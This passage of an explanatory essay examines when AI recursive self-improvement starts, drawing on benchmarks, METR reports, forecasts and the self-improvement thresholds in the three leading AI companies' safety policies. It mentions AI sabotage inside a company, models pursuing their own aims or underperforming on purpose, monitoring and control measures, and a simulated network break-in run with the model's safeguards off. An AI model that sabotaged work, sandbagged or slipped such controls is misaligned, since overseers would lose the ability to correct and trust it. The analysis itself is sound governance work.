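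AI agents are also improving quickly at messier work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance projects that clients once paid for, and people judge whether the results are at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. A rise that large would be hard to explain if skill gained on checkable tasks didn't carry over to messier ones.

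Still, a freelance project comes with a brief, and somebody has already decided it is worth doing. The agents Salvaggio describes had to make more of those decisions themselves when given research questions, and they did badly. Clients also have to check every project if they can't tell in advance which 41% will succeed.

Direct evidence about daily work has become harder to get. METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers by comparing tasks done with and without it, but more and more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The study therefore probably lost the people AI helps most. METR called the data unreliable but thought the speed-up had likely grown since its earlier study.

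### METR's count of discoveries

In August 2026 METR asked more broadly whether the world was making discoveries faster. Its researchers used AI agents to collect public records over time in software security, mathematics and algorithms. They then looked for a change of slope around January 2026, counting discoveries whether or not anyone had credited AI. This captures cases where AI helped people and nobody mentioned it, but a change of slope could also have other causes.

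The slope changed most sharply in security. The yearly pace below assumes each series continued at the same rate for the rest of 2026.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Share of 2026 flaws marked as AI finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
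| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

Not all of these flaws were trivial. In cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, the share rated low in severity fell from 7 in 9 to 22 in 36. The total number of newly disclosed flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, but the number known to be exploited rose by only 10%, according to figures METR quotes from the security company VulnCheck. Attackers can exploit a flaw months or years after it is disclosed, so the gap may close.

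METR found a likely acceleration in mathematics but had trouble measuring it. The number of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but a paper needn't contain an important result. The hundreds of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős look like enough for a proper count, but the solution dates are unreliable. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" on the main website between January 2024 and August 2025, and that some had been solved years before the site recorded it. A later rise in solved problems could partly reflect better searches of old papers.

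Progress in algorithms showed no clear acceleration in any of seven series, including two to which AI had contributed. In a public contest to train a small language model quickly, five contributions credited to AI made up a fairly small part of the total gain. In another contest, for image recognition, an AI system cut the record time by about 23%, which wasn't unusual by past standards. METR found the lack of clear acceleration puzzling, given how often AI had improved individual algorithms.

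The flat series are the most interesting for working out when recursive self-improvement started, because better algorithms feed directly into better AI. METR suggests that people may have spent much more on using AI to find security flaws, that the problems in the flat series may be harder for language models, or that their records may be worse. Companies may also be keeping their discoveries secret. Secrecy is plausible because an algorithm that halves the cost of training is worth more to a company if rivals don't have it. Anthropic has also limited how much its public models help with building frontier AI, so outsiders may be unable to match what the company's own staff can do.

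At least one of the series has since changed. METR's series on multiplying large tables of numbers tracks the best proved upper limit on an exponent that describes how fast the number of operations grows with the size of the tables. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered that limit by a total of only 0.0024, to about 2.371. In October 2026 OpenAI published a faster method that lowered it to 2.25, a drop about fifty times as large as the previous six combined. Andreas Maier reported that the company released an AI-generated proof of the matching lower limit the following month, so no method can achieve a lower exponent. The exponent describes growth for enormous tables, so lowering it doesn't by itself make any model cheaper to train. But the sudden drop shows that a flat trend in a sparse record can rule out very little.

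### The answer in late 2026

Mathematics has also advanced a lot since METR's note. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. The previous record was four in a year. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with the company's internal models. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) notes that mathematical results differ greatly in significance. Ranking problems by mentions helps account for this, although a famous problem isn't always important.

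The strategic evidence is newer still. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the network's design had been through a security review. Both of OpenAI's Astra models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. As recently as April, AISI reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

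The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successful runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 cautions that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience now, Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

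Broad productivity figures don't show any of this yet. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in businesses outside farming had grown 2.1% in a year, near the bottom of the range of growth rates over the past two years.

| Domain | Evidence | Has there been a large change? |
|---|---|---|
| Board games | AlphaZero passed champion programs within hours | Yes, in 2017 |
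| Mathematics | 32 of 100 prominent problems solved in six months | Yes |
| Finding software flaws | 2.5 to 11 times the 2025 pace in four series | Yes |
| Attacking networks | AISI's hardest test solved on every completed run | Yes, in simulation |
| Freelance projects | Success rate up from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months | Yes, though most projects still fail |
| Public algorithms | No clear acceleration by August, then a leap in matrix multiplication | Unclear |
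| AI research at Anthropic | Claude led 26% of the work in August but did none of it fully autonomously | Yes in share of work, no in full autonomy |
| US economy | Output per hour up 2.1% in a year | No |

A mathematician could conclude from this table that recursive self-improvement has already started, while an economist could conclude that it hasn't. Both would be measuring what AI can do or has changed, without testing whether AI's own improvements were causing the next ones.

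AI research is the right domain for an onset threshold because it is the only one in the table where a gain automatically affects how the next AI is built. The threshold should include the messy parts of that research, or a company could meet it by automating only its easiest experiments. Cyber offence needs a separate alarm that can go off even if research automation stalls. Economic growth works better as a later check on how far the effects have spread.

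## Telling the start apart from superintelligence

Recursive self-improvement is a process, while superintelligence is a level of ability. The process is the best-known route to that level, so people often treat the two as one event. A headline about an intelligence explosion in 2027 could mean that the process starts that year or that it is over by then. Five stages lie along the way:

1. *Contribution:* AI does part of the work of AI research.
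2. *Speed-up:* AI makes that research measurably faster.
3. *Autonomy:* AI could do the research without people.
4. *Self-sustaining progress:* each gain brings enough further progress to outweigh the rising difficulty of the next.
5. *Superintelligence:* AI is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

This is the most likely order but not the only possible one. Progress could sustain itself while people still do much of the research, if the returns to research are high enough. Autonomy also has weak and strong versions. In the weak version, which Cotra calls adequacy, AI working alone might progress very slowly. In the strong version, supremacy, people slow it down.

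### From each stage to the next

AI can contribute to research without measurably speeding it up if it saves little time, or saves time only on steps that weren't delaying the work. This was probably the case at Anthropic for much of 2023 to 2025, when people copied short snippets of code from chatbots into text editors. By June 2026, the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average between 2021 and 2025. Even that increase might not speed up research much if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

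A large speed-up doesn't require autonomy. Suppose a project used to take 20 working days, one of which went to human decisions, and AI cuts the other 19 to almost nothing. The project now goes about 20 times as fast, but it would still stop without people. *What "RSI" means and why some fear it could trigger an AI doomsday* (Scribner, 2026) reports a milder case at OpenAI, where an employee said that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models but that people still directed the experiments.

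Anthropic's Jack Clark thinks AI may soon supply most of that missing day too. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he argues that the field rarely advances through radical new ideas, which he accepts AI can't yet produce. Researchers mostly take a system that works, make it bigger, see what breaks and fix it. Some of his evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic's models speed up the code that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. AI did less well on a benchmark for turning raw language models into useful ones, where the best agents scored 25% to 28% and the companies' own human-made versions scored 51%. Both tests give the AI a score to improve, so they are weak evidence about whether it can choose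 its own research goals.

Autonomy without self-sustaining progress would require low returns to research or a serious shortage of chips. AI could then replace every researcher and speed up progress for a while, but the pace would later slow. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, finds strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. Many people, however, took METR's estimate as evidence for every later stage.

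Davidson splits the loop into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The first link now looks much stronger to him, because research labour grew surprisingly fast while AI improved by about two years' worth of ordinary progress. He learned little about the second, because a shortage of chips might cap progress at several times today's pace, and nobody would notice that cap while progress was only twice as fast as before. Overall, he thinks it "could still go either way."

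Progress can also sustain itself for a time and never reach superintelligence. Returns that start high may fall below the tipping point as good ideas run out. What AI can learn from AI research alone may also be limited. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually doubt the step from automated AI research to superintelligence, because becoming expert in other fields may require data that someone has to collect. METR's report is about automating AI research, so it gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but hasn't examined it closely.

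Finally, people could choose to stop short of superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, notes that companies or governments could slow or pause development, which would make every forecast too early. Clark's essay gives one reason they might. If a method for keeping AI's aims in line with people's is 99.9% accurate in each generation and the errors compound, it is about 95% accurate after 50 generations and 61% after 500.

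### AI 2027 as a worked sequence

The best-known attempt to put dates on these stages is *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) supplies the estimates behind the later stages, assuming that the first milestone arrives in March 2027 and that training compute doesn't grow.

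| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Median forecast (80% range) | Progress multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaper | March 2027 | Assumed | 5 | 4 years (or none, with a 15% chance) |
| Superhuman AI researcher: the same for all AI research | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 | 19 years |
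| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence: vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 | – |

The progress multiplier is how many weeks of software progress without AI equal one week with it. At a multiplier of 5, four years of human progress would take almost 10 months, and at 25 it would take about two months. The multiplier rises during the first step, which takes about four months in Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation.

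Their numbers also indicate whether the imagined loop sustains itself. Dividing each human-only time by the multiplier at the beginning of that step gives 9.6 months for the first step, 9.1 for the second and 4.6 for the third. So research speed barely keeps up with the increasing difficulty at first, then grows faster than it. This depends heavily on the assumption that a superintelligent AI researcher multiplies progress by 250. If the multiplier were only 100, the last step would take 11 months at its starting pace, longer than the step before it.

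Kokotajlo and Lifland say they rely substantially on intuition, and their ranges are very wide. The range for superintelligence extends beyond 2100, which means they gave at least a 10% chance that it wouldn't arrive this century even if a superhuman coder appeared in March 2027. They therefore didn't treat a superhuman coder as proof that superintelligence would follow within a year.

The group has since moved its dates in both directions. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Eleven months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's report to estimate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI had sped up overall progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. That put the company five months ahead of the scenario. Even their most aggressive forecast, made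 less than three months earlier, had given this less than a 4% chance.

The 1.7 isn't comparable with the multipliers in the table because they leave out the contribution of growing training compute. It is also uncertain, since METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It puts one company ahead of schedule at the speed-up stage, but that is weak evidence that the later steps will keep to the schedule.

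### Superintelligence without the loop

Human researchers might also reach superintelligence with little or no recursive self-improvement. The human-only times in the table add up to 118 years from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, but hardly anything is known about how long the last step would take. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for it runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

Those figures are for a fixed amount of training compute, but companies keep buying more chips. If AI computing capacity kept doubling every nine months, it would grow about a thousandfold in seven and a half years. A company might then reach superintelligence largely by training bigger models, if existing methods keep working at that size.

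A third possibility is a large group of AIs that are individually no better than good human professionals. Clark notes that AI agents can already supervise other agents, with some directing or criticizing the work and others doing the engineering. A firm can build an airliner that none of its engineers could design alone, and a million cooperating AIs might similarly outperform any human organization. But numbers don't help equally with every task, and a million competent mathematicians might still miss an idea that one exceptional mathematician would have had.

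AI already does part of the research, so any superintelligence would probably be built partly with AI's help. But it could still arrive while the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, as happened in Burtsev's simulation. An alarm for recursive self-improvement might not go off in that case, which is another reason to have a separate threshold for capability.

### What AI researchers expect

Researchers disagree more about the later stages than the early ones. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who accepted, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

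Seventeen of them described roughly the same path. AI first speeds up programmers, then handles parts of the research while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles. They suggested many milestones that would change their minds about how close this was:

- AI writes 10,000 lines of code without a mistake, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, the software that many researchers use to build models.
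- AI completes tasks that take a person 40 hours.
- AI makes researchers ten times as productive.
- AI trains a model with 7 billion weights almost entirely by itself, even if it can't do so reliably.
- AI invents a new way to improve models after their initial training and shows that it works on a model with about 30 billion weights.
- AI gets better at judging research ideas in fields it wasn't trained on.
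- Companies keep their most advanced systems for internal use.

Most of these concern the first three stages. None directly measures whether one gain leads to the next, which an explosion depends on.

Interviewees disagreed about what would happen once AI could do the research. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Computing power was the most common constraint, raised in 11 interviews, while data came up in five. Fifteen people distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder. Two of them thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can generate plenty of both.

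People at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Sceptics replied that companies which depend on investors have reasons to exaggerate. Both explanations could be right, and people who expect automated research are also more likely to take jobs at those companies.

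The interviewers' definition may have hidden some agreement. It described an intelligence explosion as exponential growth that becomes self-sustaining and no longer needs people, which combines the third and fourth stages. Someone who expected AI to do all the research but expected the gains to fade would have had to reject the idea. The sample was also small and not random, and the interviews took place more than a year before METR's report, so they are a better guide to the arguments than to what researchers believe now.

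### Forecasts about different stages

METR's report prompted a series of new forecasts in November 2026. Clark's dates from May.

| Forecaster | Event | Stage | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, May | AI could plausibly build its own successor with no people involved | Autonomy | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Cotra, 6 November | Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Within a year, if acceleration compounds |
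| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | Superhuman AI researcher | Autonomy | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Close to superintelligence | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Patel, 13 November | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Autonomy | Within a couple of years |
| Patel, 13 November | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | Close to superintelligence | By 2030 |
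| Erdil, 27 November | An explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Self-sustaining progress and beyond | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, 27 November | Full automation | Probably all work, including physical work | Median of 2040 |

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the nearest date for superintelligence, which is within a year by "naive extrapolation" if the acceleration compounds. This assumes that METR is right about both the doubled pace and AI's part in it, and that each improvement in AI keeps speeding up researchers by more than the extra difficulty of further research slows them down.

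An example with invented numbers shows how much compounding matters. Suppose AI now progresses at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles again after each year's worth of progress, measured at the old pace. The first year's worth takes six months, the second takes three, and ten years' worth takes just under 12 months. If the pace doubles only after every two years' worth, the same progress takes about 23 months. If it stays at twice the old pace, the same progress takes five years.

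The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to expect superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites AI's sudden success in mathematics as an important reason for the change of mind. Ord had objected that AI proves theorems but shows little sign of asking profound questions. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies want methods that work and care little about theory, so working through thousands of well-defined problems would be enormously valuable. That is a good argument that AI could do research autonomously, although testing a new training method may take far more computing power than checking a proof. Patel's date for superintelligence also depends on the assumption that automated research would make a great deal of progress in a single year.

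Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that assumption. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a 10% to 20% chance that within three years AI will keep accelerating its own progress on a fixed stock of chips. His median of 2040 is compatible with Clark's forecast, which is about when AI *could* build a successor. Their figures for the end of 2028 are also compatible. If there is a 60% chance of autonomy by then and an explosion requires autonomy first, Erdil's 20% means that an explosion would follow by the same date in a third of the cases where AI reaches autonomy.

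Clark's own statements also need sorting by stage. In October 2026 he told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that AI was progressing rapidly, and he wrote in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) that "we're in the early stages of the singularity." That is consistent with his May forecast if the early stages are when AI contributes to research and speeds it up.

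The meaning of "superhuman AI researcher" has also changed. In April 2025 the label required an AI to do the best researcher's job 30 times faster, with 30 times as many copies as the company had human researchers. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues described it roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The newer description is close to Cotra's parity, and an AI might meet it without being 30 times faster at everything.

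Some disagreement remains after this sorting, even about the same event and date. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil puts it at around 20%. They disagree mainly about the fourth stage, whether better AI can keep speeding up research when the supply of chips stays the same.

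## Thresholds in company policies and laws

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each defined a point at which AI's role in AI research requires stronger precautions. These thresholds are the closest thing to an official marker of when recursive self-improvement starts. They are voluntary, and the companies can change them, as Anthropic did three times in 2026.

The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

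| Threshold | Condition | What the company should then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D (8 July 2026) | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of AI | Carry out its plans for security, monitoring and testing, and publish risk reports with outside review |
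| OpenAI, High (15 April 2025) | AI helps as much as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have in 2024 | Tighten security |
| OpenAI, Critical (15 April 2025) | "A superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months" | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
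| Google DeepMind, acceleration (September 2025) | The company has used AI to speed up AI development, and progress is substantially faster than in the past | Tighten security, and review safety before large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation (September 2025) | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same, with tighter security still |

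### How Anthropic's threshold changed

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025 had two capability thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company then had to protect the model's weights from theft by non-government attackers and argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims.

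The higher level, AI R&D-5, was a speed-up threshold based on effective compute. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to early 2024, training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, and improvements made after training contributed a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 35-fold a year. A model would reach the level if the company saw or projected two years of such growth in one year, which is 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold. Anthropic rounded this to 1,000.

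The lower level soon became hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, hadn't reached that level, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Some of a junior researcher's tasks, such as noticing that a result looks odd, have no standard test.

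Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the entry-level threshold with one for models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic seemed about to cross the old threshold when it removed it, but version 3.0 had a separate threshold for the danger the company had associated with that level, which was sabotage by AI working inside the company. The policy no longer had an early marker for automated research between today's assistants and a doubling of the pace of progress.

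Readers then pointed out that the new wording could mean either that AI doubles the pace of progress in overall capabilities or that it doubles the productivity of researchers. The 2 April revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adopted the first meaning. The company gave an example in which compute and algorithms each improve threefold a year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that pace would mean an 81-fold gain in a year.

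Whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold depended on whether it referred to researcher productivity or overall progress. In the survey Anthropic published that month, its engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Even if the true figure was half that, the company would have met a threshold based on productivity. But overall progress also depends on chips and on how long experiments take, so it doesn't necessarily double when researchers become twice as productive.

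The April revision also added a second way to reach the threshold, which is for AI to be able to replace the whole research staff at no more than five times the cost. This limit excludes an AI that could do all the research but only at prohibitive cost, even though such an AI would meet a strict definition of autonomy.

The April version compared the pace of progress with what it would have been without AI's help. The July version requires twice that no-AI pace and also twice the fastest pace that Anthropic has seen, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. Suppose capability used to grow ninefold a year, a chip shortage cuts this to threefold, and AI's help brings it back to ninefold. AI has doubled the pace, because one year now brings as much growth as two years would have without it (3 × 3 = 9). Anthropic would have crossed its April threshold but not the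 July one, which needs 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

Anthropic explained that if AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may simply continue, and that it wants to catch "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". The revised test is therefore whether the trend "seems likely" to bring even greater acceleration, while the April test was only whether it could. Of the three companies' policies, only Anthropic's covers this dynamic as well as the rate of progress. But the change also reduces the warning the threshold gives. If the chip shortage ended, AI's contribution would suddenly show up in the overall pace, after the company had spent months officially below the threshold.

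Both changes in July made the threshold harder to reach. Determining whether Anthropic has reached it requires measurement. According to Salvaggio, METR estimated in November that the company was progressing at about twice the earlier rate.

### What happens at Anthropic's line

Crossing the threshold wouldn't by itself make Anthropic stop. Under its 2025 policy, the company committed not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 it separated what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include ambitious security research, logs of all important AI development work, and tests of whether its models have picked up harmful aims. Its recommendations for the industry are stricter, and include protecting models from theft even by attackers backed by leading governments.

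Anthropic promises to delay its work in two situations. In the first, it has a model over the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that its risks are under control, and Anthropic hasn't yet matched them. Neither situation applies if a careless competitor is close behind. This is probably the most likely case, and Anthropic could then cross its own threshold and continue, though it says it remains free to pause.

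Anthropic defends this by arguing that if careful companies stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace. The argument is reasonable, but it means the threshold mainly triggers reporting. That reporting could still be useful. If the company starts using an internal model for large-scale, fully autonomous research, its next risk report has to cover that model. An outside inspector could check for such use more easily than for a doubling of progress, because the inspector would only have to establish whether the model is running such research.

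### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI uses two levels to mark the start of recursive self-improvement. It wrote that at the High level, "AI self-improvement may be beginning to accelerate". The Critical level is recursive self-improvement itself, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. The High level is an early warning, and OpenAI is supposed to use the time between the two levels to prepare.

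The High level depends on how much AI helps researchers, so a company can't tell whether a model has reached it by testing the model alone. The company would have to compare researchers who use the AI with researchers who each have a good mid-career human engineer. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". This might not reach the High level, since a human intern contributes less than a mid-career engineer. But an AI intern can work all night and in many copies, so it could contribute more or less than the engineer.

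Either of two conditions is enough to reach OpenAI's Critical level. The first is a superhuman research agent, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator because the ability might appear before its effects do. The second is a fivefold speed-up in model development, a lagging indicator that shows up only once the effects have begun. OpenAI gives the example of the step from its model o1 to o3 sped up to four weeks, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. The speed-up must last "several months". If that means six months, six or seven generations would go by at the faster pace before the company had to act. If it means three months, about three would.

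OpenAI had not replaced this framework by September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the 2025 definition of Critical for cybersecurity almost word for word, and Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. The rating measures the ability to find and exploit security flaws, not AI research ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch lists no Critical rating for self-improvement.

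The Astra case shows how OpenAI behaves at a Critical level. It didn't wait for proof, but first announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It encrypted copies of the model, restricted access to them, and set up monitoring that alerts people who can stop the model's work. It paused any work that lacked these protections until they were in place, then released the model to the public.

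So "halt further development" can mean a partial pause that lasts until the safeguards are ready. That may be enough for cybersecurity. Delays would matter more with self-improvement, because if progress were five times as fast, taking a month to notice the problem would allow what used to be five months of progress.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind also has one threshold for speed and one for autonomy. It is concerned partly about misuse, because somebody could use a model that accelerates AI research to acquire or spread other powerful models without proper safeguards. This is why so many of its precautions concern theft.

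The acceleration level requires that the company has actually used AI to speed up its progress, so an unused ability doesn't count. The February 2025 edition gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of a substantial acceleration, but the September edition gives no number. This leaves the company more room for judgement and makes its judgement harder to dispute, since readers could disagree about whether a speed-up of 1.5 times, for example, is substantial.

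The automation level is more precise in that it includes a cost. But "any team" is a demanding condition, because Google DeepMind would not reach the level if AI could replace 19 of 20 research teams and the last one still needed people. Anthropic's condition of replacing its entire research staff has the same weakness.

### One developer under three rules

Suppose a developer's AI progress has been steady for years. Then AI makes it twice as fast for six months and five times as fast for the next six. The developer measures the speedup perfectly and knows that AI caused all of it. Its AI can't yet replace the staff and isn't a superhuman researcher, so only the speed thresholds apply.

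The developer makes 12 months' worth of progress at the old pace in the first six months and 30 months' worth in the next six, or three and a half years' worth in total.

| Rule | When the developer crosses the line | Progress since the speed-up began, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, if a doubling is "substantial" | During the first six months, as soon as it is sure of the faster pace | Up to 12 |
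| Anthropic, if the developer expects the doubling to last and lead to more | During the first six months | Up to 12 |
| Anthropic, if it waits to observe two years' progress in one | After 7.5 months | 19.5 |
| OpenAI, if "several months" means three | After 9 months | 27 |
| OpenAI, if it means six | After 12 months | 42 |

The figure of 7.5 months comes from adding up progress over the previous 12 months. At that point, those 12 months consist of 4.5 at the old pace, six at twice the old pace and 1.5 at five times the old pace. This equals 24 months of progress at the old pace (4.5 + 12 + 7.5).

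The two Anthropic rows come from the same rule, because the company counts either an observed or an expected doubling. A cautious developer could therefore follow the policy and act months before a reluctant one that also followed it, so the forecast matters as much as the number 2. In this example, the developer could reasonably have doubted during the first half-year that more acceleration was coming, since its pace was steady at twice the old pace.

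OpenAI's High level might give the earliest warning, since AI that doubles the pace of research probably helps as much as giving every researcher a good engineer. But reaching that level would only require the developer to tighten security.

The three-generation rule suggested earlier gives a date in the middle. If a generation is 20 weeks of progress at the old pace, the developer finishes its third after about six and a half months. The developer would then confirm that recursive self-improvement had started, if each model had measurably helped to build the next.

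Suppose instead that the second jump takes the developer to four times the old pace and it stays there. It never meets OpenAI's condition on pace, even though it makes four years' worth of progress every year. A threshold that combines a high multiple with a waiting period can miss a very fast process, unless the process meets the other condition, the superhuman researcher. A developer that stayed at 1.8 times the old pace would also never reach Anthropic's threshold, but it would take more than six and a half years to make 12 years' worth of progress, so people would have far longer to notice.

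### The case against OpenAI's threshold

The May 2026 post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes three main objections to the Critical level: it comes too late, OpenAI decides for itself whether it has reached that level, and nobody can measure it.

To estimate how late the threshold would apply, the post assumes that the pace of progress jumps straight from normal to five times normal and that "several months" means six. It estimates that roughly three years of progress, measured at the normal pace, would happen before the threshold applies. Under those assumptions, the figure is actually two and a half years.

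However, the post notes that assuming a sudden jump favours OpenAI. If the pace climbed steadily from one to five times normal over a year, the climb would add about three years' worth of progress, bringing the total to five and a half years. If the jump was sudden and "several months" meant three, the total would be 15 months. So the figure of three years is slightly wrong under its own assumptions but a fair middle estimate.

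The calculation leaves out the leading indicator, a superhuman research agent. If such an agent appeared before the research had sped up fivefold, OpenAI would have to act at once, with no waiting period, so the post goes too far in dismissing it as another sign that comes too late to act on. The post's better criticism is that OpenAI gives no test for this agent. "Superhuman" could mean better than the best researcher at everything, or better at most things and much cheaper, and an agent might meet one definition years before the other.

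The complaint about measurement is strongest on definitions, because OpenAI doesn't define a generation of models or say how to compare one with another, and companies choose what to release and when. The post is less convincing on statistical uncertainty. It cites an estimate that training algorithms double in efficiency every 4.5 to 14.3 months, and suggests that a fivefold acceleration might fall within such uncertainty. But the top of that range is only 3.2 times the bottom, so a fivefold change would stand out. A twofold change would not, so the argument works better against Anthropic's threshold. However, a few months of data would give a wider range than the years of data behind that estimate, so the problem still partly applies to OpenAI's threshold.

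A small multiple gives earlier warning than a large one, but it is harder to distinguish from noise, extra chips or a lucky discovery. A policy could use both, with easy precautions at the small multiple and more demanding ones at the large. OpenAI's two levels could work this way if High also had a number.

The objection that companies certify themselves is the best supported. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, outside organizations had tested the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity and its tendency to underperform on purpose. According to the post, self-improvement was the only tracked category that no outsider had evaluated. It is also the category where outsiders most need the company's help. They can test a model's hacking skill themselves, but they need internal records to find out how fast research is going.

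Anthropic's policy has a similar weakness. It requires an outside review when a risk report covers a model over the threshold and leaves out important information, but Anthropic decides whether the model is over the threshold. This weakness is less serious because a trust that helps govern the company can ask for a review at any time.

The post also cites a clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to publicly acknowledge the reduction, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause. Such a clause makes sense for each company separately, but if every company has one, the most reckless company can lower the standard for all of them.

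As a replacement, the post proposes halting development when AI can succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, which is how long the post estimates a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading machine-learning conference. METR already measures this "time horizon", but under the proposal an independent body would do so. By the post's estimate, the limit is roughly two years away if the time horizon keeps doubling about every three and a half months.

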